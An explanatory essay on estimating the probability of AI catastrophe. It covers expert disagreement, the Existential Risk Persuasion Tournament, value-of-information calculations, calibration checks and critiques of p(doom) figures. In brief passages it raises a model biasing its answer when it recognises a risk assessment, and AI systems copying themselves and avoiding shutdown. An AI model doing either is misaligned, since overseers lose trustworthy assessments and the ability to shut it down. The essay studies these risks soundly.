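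There are other reasons why skill on ordinary questions may not carry over to such events. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many superforecasters think AI forecasts well when data are plentiful, as with weather or sport, but poorly when data are sparse. The parity result also doesn't directly concern AIRO's models. The Institute chose those models for their scores on a general index of AI capability, whereas the systems it named as matching superforecasters came from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also adds its own tools for research and for combining forecasts.

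AIRO's four models also come from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. The models were probably trained on many of the same texts, including published debates about p(doom), and can find the same human forecasts online. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among four people who had investigated the question separately, and some of it may come from repeating what LEAP's experts and others have already said.

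The models are also judging a danger that systems like them might cause. Jackson and colleagues warn of this circularity, because a more capable model might recognise that it is taking part in a risk assessment and bias its answer. A developer could also train a model to sound reassuring, deliberately or not. AIRO's results show no general leniency, as the models rate AI as more dangerous than LEAP's experts do. But Opus 5's forecast for 2050 is a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's, and nobody can yet tell how much of that difference comes from better reasoning and how much from training. Policymakers may reasonably be less willing to act on these forecasts than on those of human experts, who can answer for their judgement in public.

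An assessor could treat AIRO as one additional panellist that can quickly answer questions too laborious for a human panel, such as how the risk would change if AI improved faster than expected. When each model's estimate assumed that the capability index would reach the 75th percentile of that model's own forecast for March 2027, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

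Changes in AIRO's forecasts may be more informative than their level, but only while the same models make them. If Opus 5 were replaced by a new model that forecast 7% for 2050, the median would rise from 6% to at least 6.5%, even if nothing in the world had changed. The Institute could prevent this confusion by running the old and new models side by side for a few weeks and publishing both results.

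## Finding out why experts disagree

When a panel's answers to one question run from 0.1% to 50%, an assessor will learn more by finding out why they differ than by combining them into a single figure. The experts may understand the question differently, know different facts, disagree about what causes what, start from different assumptions, or hold different values. She should check for these in this order, because a misunderstanding about the question can look like any of the others.

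At each step, the assessor can ask the experts to accept the same answer for the sake of argument and then give a new estimate. Suppose Elena puts the risk of an AI disaster at 20% and Viktor puts it at 1%, a 20-fold gap. If Viktor moves to 4% after learning that Elena also counts disasters with many survivors, their different definitions explain a factor of four, and a factor of five remains. If he then moves to 5% after reading a test result he had missed, a factor of four remains, and the assessor can ask each of them how they think a disaster would happen.

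### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together forecasters with opposing views in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part, some of them superforecasters and others experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They made forecasts in several stages and discussed them in teams. The organisers offered money prizes for accuracy, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, and also rewarded persuasive arguments.

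The median forecasts for AI appear in a follow-up study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*:

| By 2100 | Median AI expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe (more than 10% of people die within five years) | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction due to AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Summaries of the tournament sometimes give higher figures, such as 20% and 6% for the experts, but those are for all causes together.

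Dividing the second row by the first suggests that, if an AI catastrophe happened, the experts would put the chance of extinction at about 25% and the superforecasters at about 18%. These figures are approximate because both rows are medians, but the two groups seem to disagree much more about whether a catastrophe will happen than about whether it would cause extinction.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months. Short-term accuracy doesn't show which group is right, since both did about equally well on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

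Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction from AI and had too many other questions to discuss. A smaller project on AI alone, which the Institute had already run in April and May 2023, helps to test this idea. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds.

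Eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, worked with eleven "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Participants read background material, argued online and had a video call with an opponent every two weeks. On the calls, each had to summarise the other's view.

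Participants forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, so even this slight convergence was partly a response to the news.

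Such results also occur outside AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in similar projects said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that nobody's had, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

### Checking definitions

Rosenberg and colleagues counted an event as an existential catastrophe only if humanity died out, or if the world economy or population stayed below a tiny fraction of its present size for at least a million years. Someone could therefore expect AI to kill most people and still give a low probability of existential catastrophe.

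To check this, the researchers also asked about an event in which AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median concerned participant gave it a 32% probability and the median sceptic 1%. That is a 32-fold difference, compared with about 170-fold for existential catastrophe at the end of the project. The definition explains part of the difference between the groups, but it can't explain why they still disagree this much about the deaths of most people.

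The groups came much closer when the researchers extended the period to a thousand years and widened the list of bad outcomes to include a halving of the population or very low well-being. The concerned group's median was then 40% and the sceptics' 30%. Because the question changed both the period and the list of outcomes, the answers don't show how much each change mattered. The disagreement may still be mainly about timing, since the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

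### Whether the sceptics have read the arguments

Ignorance of the other side's case probably doesn't explain the gap in the 2023 project, because participants could summarise their opponents' arguments well. It may matter more among AI researchers in general. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field surveyed 111 people who work in or study machine learning, about a tenth of those he contacted. Of the respondents, 63% either didn't know the term "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it, although the idea is central to arguments such as Carlsmith's.

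Respondents who knew less about safety research also worried less. Field asked whether they were familiar with "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who were, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a weak correlation (−0.23) with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

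Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. His survey can't show this, because it measured familiarity and scepticism at the same time. Reading about the risks may make people worry, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about them than people who think the subject is nonsense.

Another complication is that about 9% of respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship that Field himself attended. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics. If the safety researchers also rated their familiarity with instrumental convergence about two points above everyone else, those ten or so people alone would produce a correlation of roughly −0.2 between familiarity and agreement that the risks are overstated. Familiarity might then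 be almost unrelated to worry among the other hundred respondents.

A better test would give the arguments to some people at random and see whether they become more worried. Field did this on a small scale, randomly assigning each respondent one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. He found no clear effect on their beliefs. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per text, and a few minutes' reading is a weak intervention. The result makes a large, immediate effect unlikely but can't rule out a smaller or slower one.

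The 2026 survey at the Harvard event suggests a different conclusion from Field's. Before the talk, people who had read a great deal about AI risk gave no higher estimates than those who had read little. Afterwards, newcomers' estimates had risen by 12 percentage points on average, while none of the ten self-described experts had raised theirs. Arguments can evidently change newcomers' estimates, at least in the short term. But *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* had no comparison group, and one of its two authors, Nate Soares, gave the talk.

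### Questions that would change a forecast

Experts who accept the same definition and facts may still disagree about cause and effect. Rosenberg and colleagues identified four such disagreements: how soon AI will far surpass people, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond. The sceptical and concerned groups both expected AI to outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% and 88% respectively, so better forecasts of that milestone would hardly bring their views closer.

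The Institute developed conditional trees to find events that would change experts' estimates. In a conditional tree, an expert names such an event, gives her new estimate if it happens and if it doesn't, and then does the same for later events that depend on the first. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters in this way. They turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how the answer to each question would change their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

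One question is whether, by 2030, AI systems in any country will do certain kinds of large-scale harm to people's rights or property. Harms that would count include freezing assets affecting at least 1% of the population for over a year, or preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

The value of information of such a question is how much a forecaster can expect its answer to change her mind. It depends on both the size of the change and the probability that it happens. One standard way to calculate it starts with the uncertainty in a probability x,

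H(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x)

which is zero when x is 0% or 100%. The question's value, as a share of the maximum, is then

value = [H(p) − c × H(p₁) − (1 − c) × H(p₀)] / H(p)

where p is the present probability of extinction, c is the probability of the event, and p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of extinction if the event does and doesn't happen. A question worth 100% would tell the forecaster for certain whether extinction will occur.

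A question about a shocking event can be of little use if the event is very unlikely. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 1%. She gives the event in one question a 5% chance, and would raise her extinction estimate to 5% if it happened and lower it to about 0.8% if it didn't. For her, that question is worth about 4% of the maximum. A question about an event that would raise her estimate to 50%, but has only a one-in-10,000 chance of happening, is worth about 0.3%.

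The question about assets and elections averaged 3.55% across the eight superforecasters, the second-highest score in a comparison with questions from popular forecasting sites. The best AI question from those sites scored 0.28%. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the sites. These figures are rough because there were only eight forecasters and they sometimes answered very quickly, but they suggest that the AI questions people most like to forecast are seldom those that would change their minds about extinction.

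In the 2023 collaboration, participants and organisers proposed about 250 such questions. One of the best asked whether, before 2030, the evaluation group METR or a similar body would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues took a typical pair, one from each group, whose forecasts were 22.7 percentage points apart. They calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap by about 5%, to about 21.5 points.

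The researchers' example of a good question helps to explain why this figure is so low. A sceptic at 1% would move to 3.4% on one answer and to 0.4% on the other, and a concerned participant at 25% would move to 6.2% or 29.7%. By the formula above, these questions are worth about 9% and 5% of the maximum. In each case, the answer that would bring the person closer to the other side has only a 20% chance, and the more likely answer would move them slightly further away.

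The two groups also wanted different evidence. Concerned participants mostly chose questions about whether alignment research would succeed, while sceptics chose questions about lethal technologies and about AI systems visibly seeking power. An assessor who wants to persuade both groups will need both kinds of evidence. McCaslin and colleagues found a similar pattern, but all their experts were concerned and all their superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so we can't tell from their study whether people's training or their existing view of the risk determined which evidence they wanted.

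### Starting assumptions

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann. Two people can't disagree if they are perfectly rational, start from the same probabilities, know each other's current estimates, and know that they both know them. The paper also notes that the assumption of identical starting points is doubtful in practice. People who still disagree after months of discussion must therefore have started from different probabilities, reasoned imperfectly, or doubted each other's reasoning.

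Rosenberg and colleagues found that the groups started from clearly different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned participants thought of what happened to other species when humans arrived, including the large mammals that died out on most continents. Both groups used base rates but drew them from different sets of past cases, and no experiment on an AI system can show which set is right.

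They also disagreed about how to treat claims about events without precedent. Concerned participants were willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. Sceptics doubted that such arguments help anyone forecast the future, though they would change their minds if AI systems demonstrated the dangerous abilities that the theory predicts. A simple formula shows how much this can matter:

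estimate = w × (figure from the argument) + (1 − w) × (figure from history)

Suppose two people agree that the argument for AI catastrophe, if sound, implies a 50% risk, and that history alone suggests 0.1%. If one gives the argument a weight of 40% and the other gives it 1%, the first arrives at a risk of about 20% and the second at 0.6%. They agree on the facts and the causal model, and differ only in how much they trust this kind of reasoning.

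The sceptics are right that a long argument can fail at a step nobody noticed. But their demand for demonstrations works only if a dangerous ability appears in some smaller way before it causes a catastrophe. An assessor could ask both sides to estimate how often similar past arguments, such as warnings about nuclear weapons or gene editing, proved right. This wouldn't fix w precisely, but it would give the two sides evidence from outside AI to discuss.

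Two people who start with different estimates can also move further apart after learning the same thing. If one puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and the other at 20%, and both agree that a new finding is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, their estimates rise to about 1% and 71% under Bayes' rule. The gap between them grows from about 20 to 70 percentage points.

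Karger and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation for the disagreement in the tournament. Participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, especially about distant events, where they were unlikely to be embarrassed by being proved wrong. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long term but not the short term, and overestimated other people's long-term forecasts. This fits biased reasoning, but it also fits a sincere belief that AI will be harmless until it becomes far more capable. People who forecast 0.1% for 2100 get as little feedback as those who forecast 50%, so they could be biased in the same way.

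### Disputes about values

Public arguments give some idea of how often each kind of disagreement occurs. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast said about AI in episodes from 2018 to March 2026, and to classify the steps of each argument as facts, forecasts, definitions, causal claims or values. They then compared optimists with pessimists and looked for the claims at which their reasoning first diverged.

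On existential risk, 40% of these root disagreements were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts and only 11% about values. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

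On jobs, 48% of the disagreements were about forecasts and 38% were about causes, but some were about values. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio, for example, both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether a change that benefits people on average calls for urgent action to help those it harms. On human relationships, about a third of the disagreements were about values, such as whether comfort from an AI companion is as good as comfort from a person. Few speakers took part in that debate, so the larger share could be due to chance.

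These percentages describe what people say in recorded interviews with one host, who also chose the guests. Speakers often leave their values unstated, and the models had to infer 42.5% of the value claims from the rest of the argument. The scheme also has no category for starting assumptions. If one speaker assumes the world always changes slowly and another doesn't, they will seem to disagree about forecasts or causes. The finding that experts mostly disagree about forecasts and causes may therefore make their disagreement sound easier to resolve with evidence than it is.

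An assessor can test for differences in values by asking each expert what she would do if the other side's probability were correct. One sceptic in the 2023 collaboration wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity. If such a sceptic and a concerned participant would both support the same safety rule, a regulator deciding on that rule needn't resolve their disagreement. But two experts who both put the risk at 5% may give opposite advice if one cares more about what would be lost by delaying AI.

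### Who gets asked

Some gaps between groups come from how people entered them. This is probably one reason why the Harvard audience's estimates were so far above the 5% median of the researchers surveyed in 2023. Suppose that 5% of a city's residents think an AI disaster at least 50% likely, and that they are 20 times as likely as others to attend a talk about it. They would make up

(0.05 × 20) / (0.05 × 20 + 0.95) ≈ 51%

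of the audience. The audience's median would then be at least 50%, although 95% of the city thinks otherwise.

The researchers' 5% isn't a neutral benchmark either. People who think AI very dangerous may avoid a career in building it, which would lower the figure among those who do build it. The 2023 collaboration deliberately selected people for their views. Its sceptics had all put the chance of extinction below 1% in the tournament, and the organisers chose concerned participants whom they expected to say more than 10%. The medians therefore show how far apart the two chosen groups remained after discussion, but not how opinion is distributed among experts.

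Selection effects also arise when some experts decline to give a number. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts about the risk that AI causes human extinction, or a comparable and permanent loss of control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, they split into three camps. The most pessimistic answers, from 60% to 80%, came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak. A third group held that nobody knows enough to give an estimate. Averaging the numbers would leave out this third group and make the panel look more confident than it was.

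CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* proposes a way to include such people. Alongside the probability, an assessor asks how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and that it won't. If one expert assigns 5% to the evidence for a catastrophe and 90% to the evidence against it, the risk lies between 5% and 10%. If another expert assigns 5% and 10%, it lies between 5% and 90%. Both might have answered "5%" to the usual question, but the second expert's answer would mostly reflect ignorance.

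### Money and reputation

People on all sides of this debate have something to gain from their answers. Engineers at AI companies have salaries, and often shares, that depend on the companies being allowed to continue, which gives them a reason to see the danger as small or manageable. But a company may also benefit when its staff describe its products as powerful enough to threaten the world. Safety researchers depend on donors who believe the risk is serious. Academics can build a reputation by warning about AI or by mocking the warnings. Superforecasters have a record of calibration to protect, which may make them wary of extreme forecasts.

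Field's results fit this picture. On the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, the average was 3.57 in industry and 1.57 among safety researchers. But the same pattern would appear if people chose work that fits what they already think and their jobs had no influence on their beliefs. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to follow people as they change jobs and see whether their estimates change afterwards.

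Open Philanthropy, which has long supported work on AI risk, funded both the 2023 collaboration and the study of conditional trees. Its staff recommended some of the concerned participants and some of the sceptics' reading. A funder worried about AI is unlikely to have wanted the main result, which was that the sceptics barely changed their views. But the choice of participants and reading could still have affected which arguments received attention.

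Pressure from colleagues is harder to see. For both groups in the collaboration, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because when people you trust change their minds, it is a sign of new evidence. Discomfort at disagreeing with friends may also be a reason. Either way, the opinions of ten experts from one circle are much weaker evidence than ten independent opinions.

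An expert's stake in the answer affects how much weight their unsupported statement deserves, though it doesn't make the statement wrong. If a company's spokesman would call its model safe 95% of the time when it is safe and 90% of the time when it isn't, his assurance has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.06. A warning from someone whose income depends on public alarm may be equally weak evidence. Statements that go against the speaker's interests are stronger evidence, and so are reasons that others can check. An assessor should ask panellists to disclose their employers, shareholdings and grants, and then recalculate the combined estimate, leaving out each interested group in turn.

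## Testing estimates of events that have not happened

Recalculating an estimate without the experts who have a stake in the result shows how much the estimate depends on them, but not whether it is right. An assessor can check a forecast of next year's fraud losses against the actual losses a year later, but waiting provides very little evidence about whether an estimate of catastrophic risk is right.

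### What ten quiet years show

Take one assessor who puts the risk of some AI catastrophe at 0.1% a year and another who puts it at 1%. If ten years pass without one, the evidence favours the first assessor by a factor of

(1 − 0.001)¹⁰ / (1 − 0.01)¹⁰ = 0.990 / 0.904 ≈ 1.09

Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right would now give the first a 52% chance. About 254 years without a catastrophe would favour the first by a factor of ten. One year with a catastrophe would favour the second by the same factor, but that evidence would come too late to be useful.

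Years without the event provide stronger evidence against very high estimates. Ten such years favour an estimate of 1% a year over one of 20% a year by a factor of about 8.4. But many of the disputed estimates are much closer together. Hubinger's 10% within a decade is about 1% a year, and the LEAP experts' 5% by 2050 with rapid progress is about 0.2% a year. Years without the event also provide almost no evidence about a danger that begins only with AI systems nobody has built yet.

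Outcomes can still show which forecasters of rare events are more accurate if there are enough similar cases. Watching 25 independent risks for ten years is as informative as watching one for 250 years. Dam inspectors can learn from thousands of dams, but there is only one world in which AI systems could take over, so assessors of that risk have to rely on indirect tests.

### How the 2022 forecasters did

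One such test is to check forecasters' accuracy on related questions that already have answers. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* finds that people who have been very accurate in geopolitical forecasting tend to remain so. *Improving judgments of existential risk* proposes tournaments that would score forecasters on short-term questions while also trying to advance the long-term debates.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had resolved, allowing a first check of the forecasters' accuracy. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could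 easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, at about the level of the tournament's third percentile.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results on three standard language model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

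| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

If the four results were independent, their ratios could be multiplied, and together they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of about 65. But they are far from independent, because one surprise, that language models improved faster than expected, probably explains all four. Counted as a single surprise, they favour the experts' view by a factor of perhaps two to four. The experts lost their lead on other topics. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, but the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024,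 while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts.

A forecaster who was wrong about the speed of AI progress isn't necessarily wrong about its dangers. Those who gave a low estimate of the risk because they expected slow progress should now raise it, but those who gave one because they expected powerful AI to be easy to control don't need to.

The Institute also found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy and their beliefs about long-run risk. Even if the comparison included all 169 participants, it could easily have missed a true correlation of 0.15, but a correlation that weak would hardly help anyone choose between estimates of 0.4% and 3%.

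Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. This also makes such tests a poor guide to catastrophe, since a rule that always predicts no change will score perfectly on human extinction every year until extinction happens. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat trend extrapolation.

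More of the questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a probability of 1% and experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by a factor of nine, and if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09, the same as ten uneventful years in the opening example.

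### Consistency and rewording

An assessor can check whether a set of forecasts is consistent before any outcome is known. The probabilities of an event and of its absence must add up to 100%. For example, a forecaster who gives 8% and 97% should be willing to pay a total of 105 euros for two bets, one on each outcome, that together are certain to return 100.

A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, but the median answers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey implied that it was. Forecasts for different periods must also be consistent. If an expert gives a 1% risk for each year from 2027 to 2036, the total risk for those ten years is 9.6%. If she also gives 10% for the whole period from 2027 to the end of 2100, that leaves only about 0.5% for the last 64 years. She may believe that the danger will pass once people learn to control AI, but more likely she answered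 the two questions separately without comparing them.

These checks can show that a set of forecasts contains an error, but they cannot show that the forecasts are accurate. For example, forecasts of 0.01% by 2030 and 0.1% by 2050 are consistent with each other, but so are forecasts of 1% and 10%.

Rewording the question is a similar test. An assessor could ask half the panel for a percentage and the other half for "one chance in how many", or ask for the chance that humanity avoids the disaster. If the answers change a lot, the panel has no settled opinion. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, for example, researchers gave dates of 2042 and 2098 for two very similar milestones.

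Stable answers are less reassuring than they seem, because experts may be remembering a published figure. Published figures could also undermine reciprocal scoring, in which organisers avoid the long wait for outcomes by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. The theory is that forecasters do this best by working out the truth. Reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring in some real settings, such as forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies. But once a tournament has published its medians, participants can do well by staying close to them, and forecasts will converge even if nobody has learned anything.

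### From small harms to large ones

Jackson and colleagues list how to validate risk models among the field's open questions. For common harms, an assessor can at least backtest her model by giving it only data from before a certain date and comparing its forecasts with what followed. For example, she could use figures up to 2023 to model nine kinds of cyberattack and forecast a 90% range for the losses from each in 2024. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the actual loss and the nine results are independent, about eight losses should fall inside their ranges. The chance of five or fewer doing so would be less than 1%, so that result would show that the ranges are too narrow.

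A researcher who tests a risk model on past events has to guard against hindsight. Experts who remember 2024 may use that knowledge in their answers, and a language model's answers may reflect it too if its training data includes later texts. Even if the risk model passes, the test supports using it only for losses about as large as those in the data.

To get from small events to large ones, an assessor needs a rule for how quickly frequency falls with size. In many kinds of disaster the number of events per year that reach size x roughly follows

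N(x) = N₀ × (x₀ / x)^α

where N₀ is the number of events per year that reach a smaller size x₀, and α says how steeply frequency falls. With ten incidents a year that kill at least 10 people, the yearly number that kill at least a million would be

| α | Expected number per year |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1.0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1.2 | 1 in 100,000 |

A small error in α, which would be hard to notice among the small incidents, changes the answer tenfold.

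Extrapolating from small events to large ones works for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. The blogger titotal explains in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI has no good trend line to extend, because it has caused far fewer deaths than terrorism. Any line would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe today's AI and not the future systems that people worry about.

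The economics writer Tim Harford, in a September 2026 Financial Times column, sees smaller harms as a more promising test. AIRO, the dashboard of AI-made forecasts, also covers losses of a billion pounds or a thousand lives, which he points out people can observe. If these forecasts are far too high or too low, there will be reason to distrust AIRO's forecasts of larger harms. If they are accurate, that will be some evidence for its forecasts of misuse and accidents, but much weaker evidence for its forecasts of a takeover, because a takeover would be a different kind of event from a fraud.

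### The case against using the numbers

All these tests are weak, and Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that governments should not rely on the estimates at all. They argued this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They republished it in September 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, because they saw p(doom) influencing public debate more than ever.

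Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in only three ways. One is to point to similar past cases, called a reference class. For car accidents, insurers' estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they compare. For a country leaving the euro, it is much less clear which cases to use, and for extinction caused by AI, Narayanan and Kapoor think no past case is similar enough. They argue that we can learn nothing from extinct animals, the industrial revolution or deadly accidents about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

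The forecaster could also derive the number from a theory, as with asteroids. Some researchers have estimated when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such assumptions far shakier than those about asteroids, and point out that the AI assumptions don't address loss of control.

The only other basis for an estimate is the forecaster's judgement, which only a good record could support. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. To show that a record can't settle this disagreement, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always reports the true probability, while the other reports 1% whenever the true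 probability is lower. To be 95% sure of seeing the better forecaster ahead, a judge would need about a trillion forecasts from each under the Brier score, or about a hundred million under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened.

These numbers are so large partly because only one event in a hundred is rare enough to matter and partly because the two people forecast different events. A judge could give both the same list of unlikely events. If one forecaster gave every event a 1% chance, the other gave each a one-in-a-million chance, and none of about 460 independent events happened, the results would favour the second forecaster by a factor of 100. A judge can therefore detect overestimates of rare events when there are hundreds of comparable events to test. Narayanan and Kapoor are still right about AI extinction, because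 it has no such set of comparable events.

Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect estimates to be too high. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites evidence that people tend to overestimate rare events and avoid probabilities close to zero. An expert who believes the probability is 0.1% can report a figure many percentage points too high, but at most a tenth of a point too low. Scoring rules may also raise estimates. A forecaster who finds 0.01%, 0.1% and 10% equally plausible gets the best expected score by reporting their mean, about 3.4%, although her median is 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as a source of inflation, but the mean is the right number for someone weighing expected losses. They leave out reasons why estimates might be too low, on the grounds that those who want to restrict other people's freedom bear the burden of proof. That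 rule is defensible in politics, but it isn't a way to find the most accurate estimate.

Their conclusion is also about legitimacy. A government that restricts, for example, the open release of AI models disadvantages people who would benefit from them, and it owes those people a better explanation than "an expert said 10%". They don't object to forecasting in general or accuse forecasters of intending to mislead. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute on LEAP, and both authors favour forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects.

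Harford adds that people make predictions for many reasons, including small talk, attention and reputation. Even an accurate number may not help. He retells the story of a computer company whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, but never seriously considered that people might get it from laptops and game consoles instead of mainframes. He wonders whether exchanging p(doom) figures helps people start a serious conversation about AI or avoid one. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026) similarly recommends examining the routes to catastrophe and the assumptions behind precise-looking figures.

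### Replies to the critics

Defenders of such forecasts reply that a government can't avoid the judgement by refusing to write it down. If a safety rule costs $10 billion and would halve the risk of a $1 trillion disaster, it pays for itself when

0.5 × p × $1 trillion > $10 billion

which means when p is above 2%. A minister who rejects the rule because of its cost is acting as if the risk were lower than that, whether or not she has ever thought of a number.

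The same is true of Narayanan and Kapoor, who write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. In a comment on their essay in the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asks how they can know this if the risk is so hard to estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and Englander thinks governments should also check that the policies help if the risk is high.

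Another reader raised a better objection to p(doom) in the comments on the 2024 essay. A policymaker needs to know what a policy measure would change, and can't learn that from an overall probability. "The risk if nobody acts" is clear for an asteroid but not for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of developing a product. This is a good reason to ask for forecasts with and without a specific measure, but not to avoid forecasts.

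Leaving out numbers also means relying on words, which obscure the same judgement. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* cites research in which people assigned numbers to phrases, and the middle half of the answers for "possible" spanned as much as 43 percentage points. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017) studied the value of precise numbers using a large geopolitical forecasting tournament. Jeffrey Friedman, one of its authors, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that forecasters gained most from precision when they described very small probabilities, for example when distinguishing 5% from 2%. This supports using numbers for rare events such as mass atrocities, but it doesn't show that anyone can tell a 0.1% chance of extinction from a 0.01% chance.

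Narayanan and Kapoor answer that numbers confuse people too. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that term only for someone whose p(doom) was about a thousand times lower. But the example also supports giving numbers, since nobody would have noticed the disagreement if Khan had only called herself a techno-optimist.

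If a single number would overstate what is known, an assessor can give a range. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates does this for an AI catastrophe by replacing single values in the calculation with ranges. The best estimate is about 1.6%, but Bates prefers to report that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. A range is most useful when compared with a decision threshold. In the example of the safety rule, a range of 3% to 20% would justify the rule, but a range of 0.01% to 20% would leave the decision unsettled. An honest range for extinction will often be similarly inconclusive, and here the critics have a strong point. Raising the chance of killing eight billion people from 0.01% to 1% raises the expected deaths from 800,000 to 80 million.

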